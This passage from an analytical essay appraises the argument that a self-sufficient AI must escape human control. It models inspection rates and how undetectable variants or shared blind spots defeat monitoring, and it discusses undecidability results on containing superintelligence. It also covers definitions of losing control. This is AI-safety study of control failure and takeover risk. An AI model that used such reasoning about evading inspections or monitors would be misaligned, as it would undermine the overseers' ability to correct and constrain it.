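For step 7, Petillo points out that chip factories use temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. People live safely near chip factories today, so this is dangerous only if the machines keep spreading. He expects them to because self-sufficient machines, unlike people, would not depend on the natural world and so would have no motive to stop before they ruin it.

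The argument doesn't cover systems that still depend on people. The puddle car needs people to mine its metals, make its chips and change its tyres, so its parts can't multiply unless people keep ordering more.

### Robot, puppet-master and psychohistorian

Petillo describes three ways to picture an advanced AI, including as a robot and as a puppet-master. The robot is a single clever machine, which might avoid a conflict with people by leaving for another planet. The puppet-master directs factories and swarms of machines like a player moving units in a strategy game. It has good reason to use Earth's resources, but it designed every unit itself, so it scraps the occasional defective one.

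The third picture comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which Hari Seldon invents a science called psychohistory, predicts the course of a civilisation and steers it with small nudges. Petillo thinks a self-sufficient AI would have to work the same way but with much less success, because the errors in its forecasts wouldn't average out as they do in the novels.

Landry and Ellen's argument applies only if the AI is like the psychohistorian, with a control system that is small compared with the machinery it controls and can do little more than nudge it. Growing parts can escape control only in that case. A single robot has no population of parts for selection to act on. A puppet-master can replace any part that stops serving its goals, which would make step 5 false.

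However, the same AI could fit more than one picture. It might run its chip factories like a puppet-master and still be unable to forecast politics or the weather. Step 5 depends mainly on how well the AI controls its own parts, and it can scrap a faulty robot without being able to forecast the weather.

### Whether selection must win

Both supporters and critics of the argument regard step 5 as decisive. A simple model shows what it requires. Let xₙ be the share of an AI's parts that grow at the expense of its goals in month n. These parts multiply faster than the others by a fraction s each month, inspections remove a share c of them, and new ones appear at a rate m. While the share is small,

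xₙ₊₁ = (1 + s)(1 − c)xₙ + m.

Suppose s is 0.1 and m is 0.001. If inspections remove 20 per cent of the growing parts each month, their share settles at about 0.8 per cent. If inspections remove only 5 per cent a month, the share doubles roughly every 16 months. The AI keeps control as long as inspections remove more than s/(1 + s) of the growing parts each month, or about 9 per cent. Selection favours the growing parts in both cases, so step 4 doesn't imply step 5. Step 5 would also require showing that no inspection could ever remove enough of them.

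The best reply is that selection also favours parts that inspections miss. If an undetectable variant grows 10 per cent faster than the rest, it goes from one part in a million to half of all parts in about 12 years. This calculation also answers a reader who suspected the argument works only over infinite time. Landry has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years.

Another reader objected that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and working well within the systems' limits, and that a more intelligent operator should do better. Suppose ten inspections each miss one variant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss only one variant in ten billion. But if one variant in 1,000 exploits a blind spot that all ten share, adding inspections with the same blind spot can't reduce the risk below one in 1,000.

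Supporters of the argument cite a Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. Workers had left out the bolts that should have held it, and several layers of checks missed the mistake. The accident illustrates how small errors can combine to defeat a safety system, but it is a poor example of errors accumulating without limit, because regulators grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

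The supporters also argue that error correction works for stored data because the computer can check the data against what it should be, whereas a learning system keeps changing its own code and has no correct version to check against. An AI could still count the copies of each part without understanding what the part does. But a part might also spread because it is useful and the AI orders more of it, and the AI would then count the extra copies as authorised growth.

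Petillo argues that an AI couldn't avoid the problem by no longer modifying itself, because it has to learn in order to do anything important, and whatever learns also changes, evolves and escapes control. But learning alone doesn't make control impossible. Some of the adaptive controllers described earlier change their own settings and still have proofs of stability, though those proofs cover much simpler systems.

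Petillo also expresses the argument as a formula,

y = xᵃ − xᵇ,

where y is the AI's effect on the world, x is its capability, a is how fast its control grows with capability and b is how fast the need for control grows. With a = 2 and b = 3, an AI with a capability of 2 has an effect of −4. If the exponents are the other way round, the effect is +4. The formula therefore restates step 5 instead of supporting it, and Petillo acknowledges that he isn't sure how anyone would prove that b is larger.

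Supporters expect a larger b because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. But a designer can prevent many of these interactions. A hundred parts can form 4,950 pairs. If the designer divides them into ten modules of ten, with one link between every two modules, only 495 pairs can interact directly. Steinhardt would warn that modules also affect each other in other ways, so the designer has to keep checking for new links.

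A well-meaning AI might also accept the argument and shut itself down, or continue to rely on people for essential parts. Supporters reply that shutting down could come too late, because the parts hardest to switch off would survive. They add that somebody else would build an AI without such restraint. That may be true, but it concerns competition between developers and doesn't show that control is impossible.

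### Whether chaos has limits

Petillo compares two kinds of physical system. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless. He thinks an AI's effects on the world are more like the three-body system.

One reader answered that chaos has limits. Nobody can forecast New York's weather a month ahead, but it is safe to say that 500 tornadoes won't strike at once, and engineers can design buildings for almost any weather the city will have. Similarly, an AI could build systems that withstand the whole range of likely conditions without knowing which will occur.

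Petillo accepted that this was a real disagreement. He asked whether the range would still be narrow after an AI introduced a new technology that changed the world and, in turn, the AI's own learning and values. The logistic map from the previous section supports both Petillo and the reader. With r = 4, its values are unpredictable but never leave the range from 0 to 1. If r rises to 4.1, the values from almost every starting point eventually leave that range and fall without limit. A designer can rely on the limits of a chaotic system only while the system stays the same, so the reader's answer is more convincing for weather than for new technologies.

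### The missing proof

Petillo writes that proving step 5 is beyond the scope of his summary. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a supporter of the proof answered that people might not recognise it, because it uses unfamiliar language and combines formal reasoning with claims about physical systems. The supporter compared it with Gödel's incompleteness theorems and asked critics to spend at least a fifth as much time understanding the argument as he spent explaining it.

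Outsiders have no reason to treat step 5 as established until independent experts have checked it. A careless reader can reject a correct proof too quickly because it is hard to follow, but difficulty isn't evidence that a proof is correct. Supporters also say that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to build such an AI. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to build, since a mistake could kill everyone, but a lack of evidence for safety doesn't prove that safety is impossible.

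### Judging arbitrary programs

Landry also appeals to a proven mathematical result about computer programs in general, which has nothing to do with selection. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use it in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that nobody can build a perfect test for whether a superintelligent AI will harm people.

Suppose a test could correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if T eventually finishes, so the test would also determine whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program (the undecidability of the halting problem), so no such test can exist.

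In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised this to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which replaces the harmful action with the calculation of some chosen function. The theorem doesn't cover facts such as how many lines a program has or whether it finishes within a billion steps, which anyone can check by counting the lines or running the program.

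The theorem also allows a test that sometimes gives no answer. An operator could run only the programs the test clears and refuse all the others, including some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring containment to stop harmful programs and allow all the rest. They also accept that an approximate test could have any error rate above zero, however small.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge makes a more basic objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Engineers need to judge only the programs they intend to run, not arbitrary ones, and they can write those programs to be easier to check. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

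Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent AI must be able to run any program, because problems such as epidemics and climate change are too complex for restricted programs. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that solving hard problems doesn't require it to. CSER's argument is better, although coding agents do routinely write and run new programs. An operator can limit how long each program runs and what it may change, which makes the control problem solvable in principle but not necessarily easy. CSER also warns that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

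In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building AI only from parts with proven properties and guaranteeing that it always stops. If its input is L bits long, a tester could then check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. For 80 bits, about ten letters of text, this would take 38 million years at a billion checks a second. They suggest a faster method, in which a judging program acts like the shields described earlier and replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default.

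This guarantee covers only single outputs. If a designer runs the model in a loop to make an agent, the agent may never stop, and a series of acceptable outputs may still have a bad result. Melo and colleagues would therefore limit the number of steps. The title of the later version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), is too optimistic, because a system that always stops can still do harm before it stops. Like the monitors described earlier, the judging program has to detect the harm.

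*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the same mathematics to reach a broader conclusion, that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But some of a system's behaviour can be predictable even if no procedure can answer every question about the system. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, yet we can predict that its calculator will add correctly.

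Undecidability limits what anyone can verify about a system before it runs, but an operator can still correct the system through feedback, which doesn't require predicting its behavior in advance. Feedback doesn't help if the first failure is an irreversible catastrophe.

### What having control means

Whether control must fail also depends on how one defines control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, note that researchers often discuss losing control without defining it. Many of the definitions they review concern loss of control over the AI, such as when human oversight fails to constrain it. They instead define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come true anyway, such as the sun rising.

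On this account, control requires four things: someone who can set and change goals, a working control loop, enough possible responses to deal with disturbances (Ashby's law), and sufficiently compatible goals across the different parts of the system.

By this definition, people can lose control without a machine gaining it, as when AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court. Control also comes in degrees and depends on whose goals are considered. If a company's taxis arrive on time but splash a pedestrian, the company can be in control while the pedestrian, who wants to stay dry, is not. The company can also misjudge one puddle and still control its fleet.

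Nobody controls every effect of their actions, but to keep the Earth habitable, an AI would need to control only the effects that threaten habitability. This weakens the argument that limited control makes disaster inevitable. Landry replies that he means the effects that threaten habitability, and that an AI couldn't predict or prevent them all. That is a stronger claim than saying that sensors and models have general limits, and it again depends on step 5.

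Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it reliably, and that choice matters a great deal over long periods. Suppose a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of disastrous failure each year. The total risk is about 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years, and it approaches certainty if the system runs forever. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and falls each year by 1 per cent of its previous value, the total risk over all time is only about 9.5 per cent.

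An imperfect system is certain to fail eventually if its risk of failure stays constant, but not if the risk falls fast enough. People can lower the risk by learning from failures, as they have in aviation, if the early failures are small enough to survive and study. Landry and Ellen argue that this would not work for a self-sufficient AI, because its failures could spread before anyone understood them.
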